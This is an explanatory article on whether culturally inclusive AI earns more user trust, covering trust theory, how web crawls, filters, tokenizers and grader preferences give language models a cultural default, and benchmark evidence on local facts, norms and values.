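# Cultural inclusion in AI systems and its effect on user trust

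## The claim that culturally inclusive AI is more trusted

Cultural inclusion in artificial intelligence (AI) means building AI systems that draw on the knowledge of people from many cultures and work well for them. It covers the text and speech a system learns from, the people who design and test it, and the languages and customs it can handle. Companies, governments and researchers often justify this work by arguing that people will trust an inclusive system more. Experiments can test this causal claim.

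The strongest version of the claim is that AI systems learn mostly from English-language and Western material, so they serve everyone else less well. If developers widen the material and involve people from other cultures in the design, the argument goes, the system will start to give those people answers that fit their lives. They will notice the improvement and, with good reason, trust the system more. Governments have a stake in this trust. The United Nations, in its final report on AI, counts a lack of trust among the causes of "missed uses", the benefits people forgo because they don't use a helpful technology.

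Culture here has the broad sense used in *Global AI cultures*, a column by Natale, Biggio, Arora and eleven other scholars (2025). Following the critic Raymond Williams, the column defines culture as all the ideas, customs and social behaviours that make up the way of life of a nation or a group within it. Groups within a nation are easy to overlook. An answer that suits a lawyer in Lagos may not suit a farmer outside Kano, even though both would be "Nigerian" on a questionnaire.

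Inclusion can refer to who takes part in making a system or to whom the system serves. A company can achieve one without the other, for instance by hiring engineers from thirty countries to build a product that works only in English. Inclusion usually appears under the broader heading of responsible AI, which covers the principles and practices by which organisations say they make AI fair, safe, accountable and inclusive.

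### Who makes the claim

Much of the official language comes from the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO adopted in November 2021 and its member states apply voluntarily. UNESCO makes diversity and inclusiveness one of its four core values and asks states to protect it throughout an AI system's life, from research to retirement. States should promote development teams and training datasets that reflect their populations, and ensure that training data do not foster cultural inequality, with particular attention to regions where data are scarce. They should also encourage AI with locally relevant content and examine how translation software and voice assistants affect endangered languages and local dialects. UNESCO says that local customs and religious traditions deserve full consideration, but that human rights take precedence over them.

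UNESCO's claims about trust in the same text are more careful than those of many people who cite it. UNESCO describes trustworthiness as an outcome of putting all its principles into practice, and wants people to have "good reason to trust" AI systems. It links fostering users' trust to transparency. Inclusion therefore helps make a system deserving of trust, but users may still not trust it.

In September 2025, an expert group convened by UNESCO urged states to include culture in their national AI strategies and to counter "algorithmic homogenisation", the tendency of automated systems to make cultural products alike, according to *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*, a summary by NEMO, a network of European museums. At UNESCO's AI ethics forum in Riyadh a year later, the head of the Saudi Data and AI Authority argued that countries should share principles but adapt their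 policies to their own cultural contexts, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, makes a more commercial version of the claim in *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026). It argues that poor cultural fit drives people away, which leaves developers without usage data from those communities, so later models improve less for them and the gap widens. Cohere supports this with a survey of 81 volunteers from more than 22 countries. The survey provides little evidence about trust itself. One respondent wrote that better handling of mixed languages and regional differences would make AI feel "more natural and trustworthy". The sample is also poorly suited to the argument, because anyone whom cultural mistakes had already driven away was unlikely to answer.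 Cohere recruited through social media and research communities, half the respondents worked in technology or engineering, and 85 per cent used AI at least once a day.

Natale and colleagues argue that attention to culture makes AI both fairer and more effective, because a system that can adapt to more settings reaches more people. They also argue that notions of trust differ between cultures, which affects how people adopt the technology. If they are right, it may not be possible to measure the trust of users in Seoul and São Paulo on a single scale. In *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) review research on multilingual models and argue that these models need culturally diverse data to serve all their users equitably. They count data quality among four attributes of a trustworthy model, but they associate maintaining users' trust with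 another of the four, human oversight.

### How a language model learns

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given a stretch of text, these programs estimate what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. They learn to do this in two stages.

In pre-training, developers train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and a training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely next time. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It learns common patterns thoroughly, but rare ones badly or not at all. This puts speakers of low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing AI, at a disadvantage from the start. Shi and DiFranzo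 note that only a small fraction of the roughly 7,000 spoken languages are well represented in the training data.

After pre-training, a model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People write sample answers or choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they wrote or chose. Other AI models now do part of this grading, following written guidelines. Manners and values directly affect these judgments, since one grader may admire a blunt "no" that another finds rude.

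Both stages shape the model's cultural default, which is the language, knowledge, norms and values it uses when nobody specifies the user's culture. For example, if a user asks for a wedding menu without naming a country, the menu will reflect this default. Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match the knowledge, norms or values of a particular cultural community.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

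Trust is a user's willingness to be vulnerable to a system because they expect it to serve them well. This definition adapts one that *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) proposed for people who work together. In that paper, the person who trusts must have something to lose, and must accept that risk whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. A user takes such a risk when she asks a chatbot whether a child's rash needs a doctor, but she risks nothing when she asks for a limerick, so her satisfaction with the limerick reveals little about trust.

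Reliance is what users do, such as accepting a suggestion, as distinct from what they say about trust. Mayer and colleagues likewise separate the willingness to take a risk from taking it. They point out that people cooperate with colleagues they distrust, for example because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or because they have no alternative. People also use software they distrust, so heavy use is weak evidence of trust. In Cohere's survey, 63 per cent of respondents reported that AI had violated their cultural norms at least once and 85 per cent used it daily or more, so at least 48 per cent must have been in both groups.

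Predictability is also a poor substitute for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news. Employees can predict how the boss will react, but they don't want to deliver the news. A chatbot that always answers as if its user lives in the United States is similarly predictable, and a user in Manila can learn to correct for this without trusting the chatbot.

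A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust, regardless of how users feel about it. A user's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on each topic. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about French tenancy law but only 60% of questions about Senegalese tenancy law. A tenant in Dakar who trusts it equally on both has badly calibrated trust. If a warm greeting in Wolof raised her trust further without improving the legal answers, it would harm her.

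### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues argue that trust depends on the truster's general propensity to trust and on how the truster perceives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

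A single cultural mistake can damage a user's trust in a chatbot's ability, benevolence and integrity. One of Cohere's respondents complained that AI's estimate of the average cost of a wedding bore no relation to real costs in Egypt. A bride in Cairo who received such an answer would think less of the chatbot's ability. If the budget assumed an American venue and American guests, she may conclude that its makers had somebody else in mind, and doubt their benevolence. If the chatbot then advised her to do without the *shabka*, the gold jewellery that a groom customarily gives, because it is a waste of money, she would doubt its integrity too, since the advice applies principles to her family that she does not share.

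In the model, ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. A developer who corrects the prices improves only the chatbot's ability. A chatbot that starts using Cairene expressions but still gives the wrong prices may seem kinder without being more competent.

Mayer and colleagues' account fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that the truster sees the other party as acting with a will of its own, and a chatbot is at best a doubtful case. Some of a user's judgements about goodwill probably attach to the company behind the chatbot, but a firm that adds Swahili to win customers in Kenya has not shown benevolence in this sense, because its motive is profit. Mayer and colleagues also expect integrity to count most early in a relationship and benevolence to matter more as the parties deal with each other, so an experiment in which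 people meet a chatbot once may miss much of benevolence's effect on trust. They also note that the propensity to trust varies with cultural background, so a difference in trust between two countries need not come from the system at all.

### The claim as a chain

With these terms, the claim becomes a sequence of causes and effects:

1. Diverse data and design change the model.
2. The changed model gives answers that fit its users better.
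3. Users notice.
4. Their trust rises.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. New data may barely change the model. A small collection of Yoruba text can have little effect when the model also trains on thousands of times as much English text, and graders in post-training may pull the model back towards one style. A diverse team changes little if it has no say over the mix of training data or the grading.

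A model that has changed may still not give better answers. It may have learned about a culture from outsiders' stereotypes, or it may have learned a local norm but apply it only when a user asks. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article from the Korea AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme, describes a less obvious problem. When someone asks a question in a low-resource language, models tend to draw on the few documents available in that language, so the answer is often unreliable. Using local sources can therefore make an answer worse, even though it looks like cultural fit.

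Users may also fail to notice better answers. They see their own conversation but not the one the older model would have produced, and a good fit is less noticeable than a bad one. Few people remark on a correct form of address, for example. Some users will never see the improvement because they don't use AI in their first language. Among Cohere's respondents whose first language was not English, nine in ten switched to another language, usually English, when they used AI. If a developer improved a model's answers in Hindi, Hindi speakers might not find out for some time.

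Even users who notice that a system is culturally inclusive may trust it no more than before, because they worry about privacy, dislike the company, or find it presumptuous when a foreign product adopts their manners. Trust can also rise when the model has not changed. A diversity cue, which is information shown to users about how varied a system's training data or data labellers are, could have that effect.

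Each link that could fail makes the whole chain less likely to hold. If each link held in four cases out of five, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold in about two out of five. Evidence for one link is also not evidence for the next. A test that finds better answers does not show that anyone notices them, and a survey in which people ask for more local knowledge does not show that they would trust a system that had it.

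### Inclusion as something owed

Cultural inclusion can also be defended as something people are owed, and this argument would hold even if inclusion did not increase trust. UNESCO grounds its principles in human rights and dignity. Its *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era* (2025), a consultation draft, starts from the premise that language rights are integral to human rights, and calls for communities to control how others collect and use their linguistic data. On this view, a Quechua speaker has a claim to AI that works in Quechua, whatever its effect on her trust. Similarly, a defendant who does not speak the language of the court should have an interpreter, even if a study found that interpreters do not change defendants' trust in judges.

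The claim that culturally inclusive AI is more trusted is a prediction, so experiments can count against it. A claim about what people are owed needs a moral argument, and experiments can't settle it whether or not they find that inclusion raises trust. Natale and colleagues point out that many Indigenous communities in Latin America and the Pacific might not want companies to train models on their data. A developer who took the data anyway would wrong those communities, even if the resulting model fit them better and they trusted it more.

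## How training data gives a model a cultural default

Before pre-training, developers collect text, filter it and split it into units called tokens. Each of these steps affects a model's cultural default, as does post-training, so the share of English in the original text is only a rough guide to how the finished model behaves.

### Collecting the text

Much pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. English was the main language of 40.6% of its pages in July 2026, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) puts English speakers at only 18% of the world's population. Arabic has several times as many speakers as Turkish but makes up about 0.7% of the archive, compared with 1.3% for Turkish.

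Estimates of language use across the web as a whole disagree widely. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, from the survey firm W3Techs, counts websites, while *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates pages.

| Language | Websites (W3Techs, August 2026) | Common Crawl pages (July 2026) | Web pages (OBDILCI, April 2026) |
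|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.5% | 40.6% | 20.1% |
| Chinese | 1.3% | – | 19.0% |
| Turkish | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Persian | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Arabic | 0.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Bengali | 0.1% | – | 1.5% |

The first and last columns roughly agree on Turkish and Persian but differ about fifteenfold on Chinese and Bengali. The choice of sites to sample may explain part of the difference. OBDILCI argues that lists of the most visited sites favour European languages, and its figure for Hindi falls from 3.8% of all pages to 0.75% on the million most visited sites. A model learns from the text its developers actually downloaded, and English leads by a wide margin in Common Crawl. But if OBDILCI is right, the crawlers miss a good deal of Arabic text, and some of the scarcity comes from how people collect text rather than from how much exists.

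In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler argues that AI models are often not accurate enough to be useful in poorer countries because those countries' languages are under-represented online. He plotted the number of speakers of each language against the number of web addresses in it, and found this under-representation even in languages with hundreds of millions of speakers. He did not measure accuracy. The longer analysis behind his article, by Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, relies on a 2024 paper for the link between online presence and accuracy.

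More direct evidence comes from Bengali, which has about 285 million speakers. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation of ten open models, which did worse in Bengali than in English across model families. The gap varied with model size and with how efficiently the model split Bengali text into tokens. The gap fits Mahler's argument, but this variation means that the amount of training text is only one of several possible causes.

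Two languages with equal amounts of text can also differ in who wrote it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state media in FineWeb-2, an open training collection built from web crawls. A model trained on this collection gets 17.8% of its Uyghur pages, 8.3% of its Turkmen pages and 6.8% of its Khmer pages from state outlets, but only 0.2% of its Chinese pages, because the collection contains much more Chinese writing from other sources.

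The genres in the training data also shape a model's cultural default. Persian has plenty of raw text, but according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, news, blogs and web pages can dominate a collection while clinical notes, contracts, private conversation and regional usage remain sparse. A model trained on such a collection can learn how Tehran newspapers write about marriage, but much less about what an aunt in Shiraz would tell her niece about it.

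Some developers fill the gaps by automatically translating English text. In Stanford University's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo says that text translated into Vietnamese this way made sense word by word, but the phrasing was highly unnatural. Translation also leaves the subject matter unchanged, so an American advice column remains American when translated into Vietnamese.

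Meta trained its Llama models mostly on English text. About 90% of the training data for Llama 2 (2023) was in English, and only about 5% of the data for Llama 3 (2024) was in other languages, according to the anthropologist Gareth Barkin in Asia Times. But Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2, so that 5% is about 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's entire training data. A model's training data can therefore include much more about Indonesia than its predecessor's did and still contain far more American material.

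Similar figures for today's leading models are hard to find because, according to Barkin, the major commercial developers don't publish them. The cultural makeup of training data is also getting harder to determine, because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Wilson and colleagues report that such text made up around 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4. This text probably carries over some of the cultural default of the models that wrote it, even if it is entirely in Thai.

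### Filtering

A raw web crawl contains spam, duplicates and pornography, so developers discard much of it. They usually start by using an automatic tool to sort pages by language. Many of the most popular tools recognise no more than about 200 languages, according to *CommonLID* (2026), so pages in the thousands of others get a wrong label or none. Tools with wider coverage learn the rarer languages mainly from Bible translations and other religious texts. One of them, GlotLID, tends to select religious pages when it sorts the web. The training data may therefore make speakers of a small language seem far more devout than they are.

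Developers next apply quality filters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common kind, in which developers train a small language model on Wikipedia, use it to calculate how improbable each web page is, and drop the improbable pages. The remaining pages resemble Wikipedia. A village newsletter full of nicknames and unedited speech would score badly even if it were accurate. The same review cites a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, which found that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

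Developers often choose among data filters by training a model on the text each filter keeps and comparing the models' test scores. If the tests contain little about life in rural Guatemala, filtering out text on that subject won't noticeably lower a model's score.

Other filters look for hateful or sexual content. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on English sentences from Common Crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, they compared how often each filter flagged those mentioning different groups. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It also flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while a filter trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged 0.4% of the same sentences.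 Two linguistics students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged.

These percentages overstate how much a filter removes from the whole web, because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged. Stranisci and colleagues also didn't train a model on the filtered text, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

Even the pages that pass filtering may represent a group poorly. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, in open pre-training collections. It found that the variety was under-represented and that many of the documents misrepresented natural usage or reinforced stereotypes. Hip-hop lyrics, for instance, are easy to find on the web but differ from everyday conversation.

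*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of a filter's effect, using image-recognition models that learn to match pictures with captions. Developers of such models commonly keep only pictures with English captions. The team trained some models on this English-only set, others on pictures from around the world with their original captions, and others on the same worldwide pictures with captions machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion picture-caption pairs, so differences in the amount of training can't explain the results.

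| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, captions translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet (mostly Western pictures) | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, and one labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower. On household objects, accuracy was 32.5 percentage points lower for the poorest homes than for the richest. Training on worldwide data cut that gap to 27.4 points but barely changed the results for Swahili and Tamil concepts.

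Both sets of models in the table were trained only on English text, so the gain came from the pictures. This suggests that a filter for language can remove cultural knowledge that has little to do with language. The table also shows that the filter improved ImageNet scores, which explains why it became popular with developers who judged their models by that test. *FineVision* (2025), which presents a later image-text dataset, cites the result as a warning that common filtering practices can do harm. But the experiment tested whether models recognise objects and places, so it can't show whether filtering also changes the values in a chatbot's advice.

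### Cutting text into tokens

Before pre-training, developers choose a fixed list of tokens, the chunks of text the model reads and writes. The usual method is byte-pair encoding. A program starts with bytes, the small units computers use to store characters, and finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text. It adds the joined pair to the list and repeats this until the list is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other scripts stay split into fragments.

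Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured the consequences for the languages of India. They took 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated, counted the tokens in each language, and divided by the count for English:

P = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English for the same sentences

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
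| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 4.43 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 5.04 | 1.21 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 9.73 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 8.93 | 1.81 |

Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 80 in another language, so that the ratio P is 4. Hindi is close to this on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Commercial developers charge by the token. At $10 per million tokens, a service that writes a million such sentences pays $200 in English and $800 in the other language. A model's context window, the number of tokens it can take into account at once, is also limited. A window of 128,000 tokens holds 6,400 of the English sentences but only 1,600 of the others, so a long contract may fit in English but not in the other language. The user also waits about four times as long for an answer, because the model writes one token at a time.

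The differences between the columns show how much the ratio depends on the developer. OpenAI roughly doubled its token list between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and cut the Hindi ratio by two-thirds, but the Santali ratio got slightly worse. Sarvam, an Indian company, brought the ratio to 2.5 or below for every language in the study. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports a similar pattern in other languages. OpenAI's 2024 token list needs 6.8 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English and 3.1 times as many for Yoruba. But with Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, both Chinese models, a Chinese text takes fewer tokens than its English version.

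Arimbur and colleagues, like Câmara, work for companies that develop rival technology, so both have a reason to stress the problem. But anyone can repeat the counts, and the results are similar where they overlap. Using different texts, Arimbur and colleagues found a ratio of 1.72 for Bengali on GPT-4o, Câmara found 1.69, and Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) found 1.56 in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*.

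Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, report a higher ratio of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, but that figure is for the older token list of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of language. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service bot with 100,000 chats a month would cost about $600 in English on GPT-4o and $3,000 in Odia. On Sarvam's largest model, the Odia version would cost less than a tenth as much as the English version on GPT-4o.

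High token ratios make AI slower and more expensive, which may keep people from using it in their own language. It is less clear whether they also make a model worse at the language. Roy and Roy argue that they do, because the model has to learn meanings from fragments. In their example, the error message "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali. A fixed number of training tokens also holds less content in a language with a high ratio. But Arimbur and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that using fewer tokens doesn't by itself produce a better model.

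### Learning from people's preferences

A common way to use graders' choices in post-training is to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives every answer a score *r*. The developer fits the scores so that the probability of a grader preferring answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

and then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

A user might ask a chatbot what to do about a mother-in-law who visits too often. Answer A recommends raising the matter with her directly, and answer B suggests asking an older relative to speak to her privately. If 70% of graders prefer A, the formula gives A a score about 0.85 higher than B. The scores don't record who the other 30% were, even if nearly all of them came from the same two countries. A chatbot that simply maximises its score will recommend directness every time, rather than seven times in ten. Developers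 usually limit how far the chatbot may drift from its earlier behaviour, which reduces the effect, but the chatbot still tends to favour the majority's preference more strongly than the graders did.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models before and after post-training. Post-training improved the models in several languages, but it also created disparities between English dialects and in how well the models matched opinions from different countries. A model can therefore become more fluent in a language without its opinions moving closer to those of the people who speak it.

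Later research has examined whose preferences are available to developers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and developers compete for a high ranking. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a large collection that the site's operators released in 2023. Of these, 76.3% were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. A developer who tunes a model to win these votes is therefore largely catering to English speakers, though the site's visitors may have changed since 2023.

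Paid graders are a different group, and many live outside the West. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. Thirty-three of them checked user preferences as part of their work, and 51 said they had worked directly for OpenAI. Employing Kenyan graders doesn't make a model follow Kenyan norms of politeness, because graders usually follow a company's written instructions. A worker whose pay depends on following those instructions has little reason to mark down an answer that her own family would find offensive.

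Post-training seems better at changing how a model uses its knowledge than at adding to it. Drawing on earlier experiments, Câmara argues that models acquire their knowledge in pre-training, while later training mostly teaches format. Models learn new facts slowly in post-training, and learning them makes a model more likely to make up others. If so, graders from Lagos could teach a model to be more polite by Nigerian standards, but they could do little to fill a gap in its knowledge of Nigerian law.

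### English inside the model

A model may also favour English in its internal calculations. It processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Normally only the last list becomes a word, but researchers can convert an earlier one to see which word it most resembles. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2. When the model translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the lists from the middle layers most resembled the English word "flower", and the Chinese word appeared only near the end.

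Barkin cites a University of Oxford study as further evidence. According to his summary, models routinely do their core reasoning in English and translate the result at the end, so a user receives an answer in perfect Indonesian whose underlying logic comes from elsewhere.

The experiment on Llama 2 does not support a conclusion that strong. The middle layers may hold a concept that belongs to no language, and "flower" may be the nearest label only because most of the model's vocabulary and training text is English. Wendler and colleagues describe a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model thinks in English. Llama 2 is also an extreme case because so little of its training text was in other languages, and models trained on a more even mixture may work differently.

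Processing a prompt through English internally does not necessarily change a model's answer. The French word *fleur* loses little meaning when represented as "flower". A word with no English equivalent could lose more, but to show this, researchers would have to alter the internal representation and see whether the cultural content of the answer changed. Without such an experiment, it remains possible that a model gives American advice in Indonesian simply because most of the advice in its training data is American.

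### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Barkin's own experiments with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that a model can describe a word's cultural meaning without applying it, which matters for any attempt to change a default. He tested the Indonesian word *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame". Anthropologists describe it as more social, an awareness of one's place among other people that someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked them to define the word, but when he merely used it while describing a situation, they treated *malu* as a private emotion. One representative answer suggested managing it through self-reflection and building confidence.

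The models had the knowledge but did not use it by default. In the Milad Tower case, by contrast, the model had probably been trained on too few pictures of Tehran to recognise the building. Missing knowledge usually results from how the training data was collected and filtered, and rewording the question will not bring it out. Unused knowledge can result from post-training, but also from how often each culture appears in the data. If a model is trained on twenty American texts about weddings for every Indonesian one, it may have detailed knowledge of both and still describe an American wedding when the user doesn't name a country. Doubling the Indonesian texts would add to its knowledge of Indonesian weddings, but American texts would still outnumber them ten to one.

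A developer can look for the difference by asking about a custom directly and then posing a problem in which it matters. The test is imperfect because a model can know a custom's definition without knowing how people act on it. For example, a model may have read several encyclopedia entries on *malu* but hardly any conversations between Indonesians who felt it. It would answer the direct question correctly but fail the problem because it lacks knowledge, and an instruction to "answer as an Indonesian would" might produce little more than the encyclopedia entry.

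## Where cultural gaps appear in model outputs

A model's cultural default can lead it to get facts about local life wrong, misjudge social norms, lean towards one society's values, or phrase an acceptable answer in a way that users find jarring. Facts and norms are easier to test because people from the culture can supply the right answers for researchers to check the model against. Values have no right answer, so researchers compare the model's opinions with those of people in different countries. Most of the dispute about cultural bias is over how far to trust that comparison.

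### Facts about local life

Suppose a user in Addis Ababa asks a chatbot how to use leftover injera, the sour flatbread that Ethiopians eat with many meals. A cook there might make *firfir*, torn injera in a spiced sauce. If the model's training data mentioned injera only as a kind of bread, the chatbot might suggest making croutons instead.

*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed, writing 100 questions for each of 136 varieties. Each question has one right and one wrong answer, and about 60% of the questions involve local food, customs or other culture-specific matters. Some commercial models averaged more than 90% accuracy across languages.

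The team also wrote 103 questions about physical common sense, with as few local references as possible, and translated them into 131 varieties. The best commercial model scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) averaged over 25% lower in Sub-Saharan African languages than in European or East Asian ones. Because the questions have so little local content, these gaps mostly reflect how well a model handles each language. A model that gives a bad answer about Ethiopian food in Amharic may therefore be weak in Amharic rather than lack knowledge of the food.

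Picking the right answer from two is also easier than writing one. Sixteen of the 146 teams behind *Global PIQA* drafted questions with a language model. The two that reported how many drafts they kept used only 14.6% and 22.0% of them.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a harder test, in which models write free-form answers to 2,278 questions about Indian culture and daily life. Indian experts wrote the questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and gave each question its own marking scheme. An AI grader awards points for each item in the scheme that the answer satisfies. According to the Indian exam-preparation site Adda247, GPT-5 scored 34.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3%, Grok 4 28.5% and GPT-4o 20.3%.

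These scores are low partly because OpenAI tested each question on its own strongest models and kept only the questions that most of those models failed. GPT-5's score therefore doesn't mean that it gets two-thirds of all questions about India wrong. The selection also puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against Google's and xAI's. Progress over time is easier to interpret. GPT-5 scored nearly three times as high as GPT-4 Turbo (12.1%), even though OpenAI had not used GPT-4 Turbo to select the hard questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do considerably better.

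### Social norms

A taxi driver in Iran may tell a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." The passenger should insist on paying, because the offer is part of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. A model that plays the passenger breaks this norm if it takes the offer literally and accepts the free ride.

For *We Politely Insist* (2025), Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues wrote 450 role-plays of this kind and tested five models from 2024 on them: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama further trained on Persian text. About 70% of the role-plays call for taarof. In the others it would be out of place, as when an employee offers the chief executive a traditional drink from the employee's culture and refusing would seem disrespectful. The team also gave 30 of the role-plays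 to 33 people, 11 in each of the groups below.

| Who responded | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers (Persian learned in the family) | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

In scenes where Iranians would expect taarof, the models did no better than people with no Iranian background. Their high scores in the last column may not reflect any knowledge of Iran, since a direct answer is correct there. GPT-4 marked the replies against a description of the proper behaviour for each scene and agreed with human markers on 94% of a sample of 50.

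Translating the scenes into Persian raised every model's score. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. The English version already placed the scenes in Iran, so the translation added no information about the setting. The models must therefore have learned a good deal about taarof that they didn't apply in English, much as Barkin's chatbots could define *malu* without applying it. Deleting the mention of Iran from the English scenes barely changed the scores of the three larger models.

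### Communication style

Even when a model does the right thing, its phrasing may grate. Suppose an Iranian colleague praises a report, and its writer asks a chatbot to draft a reply. "Thank you, I worked hard on it" is courteous in English, but many Persian speakers would deflect the praise, perhaps by saying that the colleague's help had made the report possible.

The models that Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested had the most trouble with compliments and requests. Their requests were often polite but too direct for Persian. The team also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, which rates the politeness of English text. The program rated 84.5% of them as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations in the scenes that called for taarof. A developer who relied on the program would miss this gap. These figures cover only one culture, and they don't cleanly separate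 style from norms, because taarof governs both what people do and how they phrase it.

### Values

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked models whether people should be able to decide when and how they die. American models agreed, while Chinese models disagreed. The question is about values, so neither answer is a factual error.

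When questions about values have no right answer, one way to test a model is to look at how many points of view its answers include. *WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 175 open questions and measured how evenly its answers drew on different cultural perspectives. GPT-4o's answers were narrow, scoring 13% on a scale where an even spread would score 100%. Researchers usually use surveys to find out whose values a model leans towards.

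### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

The usual method starts with a survey that people in many countries have already answered. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) uses one by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. It has 24 questions, many of them about work, with answers numbered from 1 to 5. Together the answers give scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power).

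The researchers put every question to the model many times, as though each run were a different person, and average the answers. Luther and Brown used 50 completed surveys per model. They then convert the averages into dimension scores with Hofstede's formulas. The one for power distance is

Power distance = 35 × (*m*7 − *m*2) + 25 × (*m*20 − *m*23) + *C*

where *m*7 is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and *C* is a constant that moves the whole scale up or down. If a model's averages on these four questions were 3.0, 2.0, 3.2 and 3.4, and *C* were 50, its score would be 35 − 5 + 50 = 80.

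The last step is to compare the model's scores with each country's human scores. Suppose the model scores 80 on power distance and 40 on individualism. Country A, at 90 and 40, is 10 points away. Country B, at 50 and 80, differs by 30 points on power distance and 40 on individualism, so the straight-line distance is √(30² + 40²) = 50. Luther and Brown add up the differences instead, which gives 10 for A and 70 for B. The model is closer to A by either measure.

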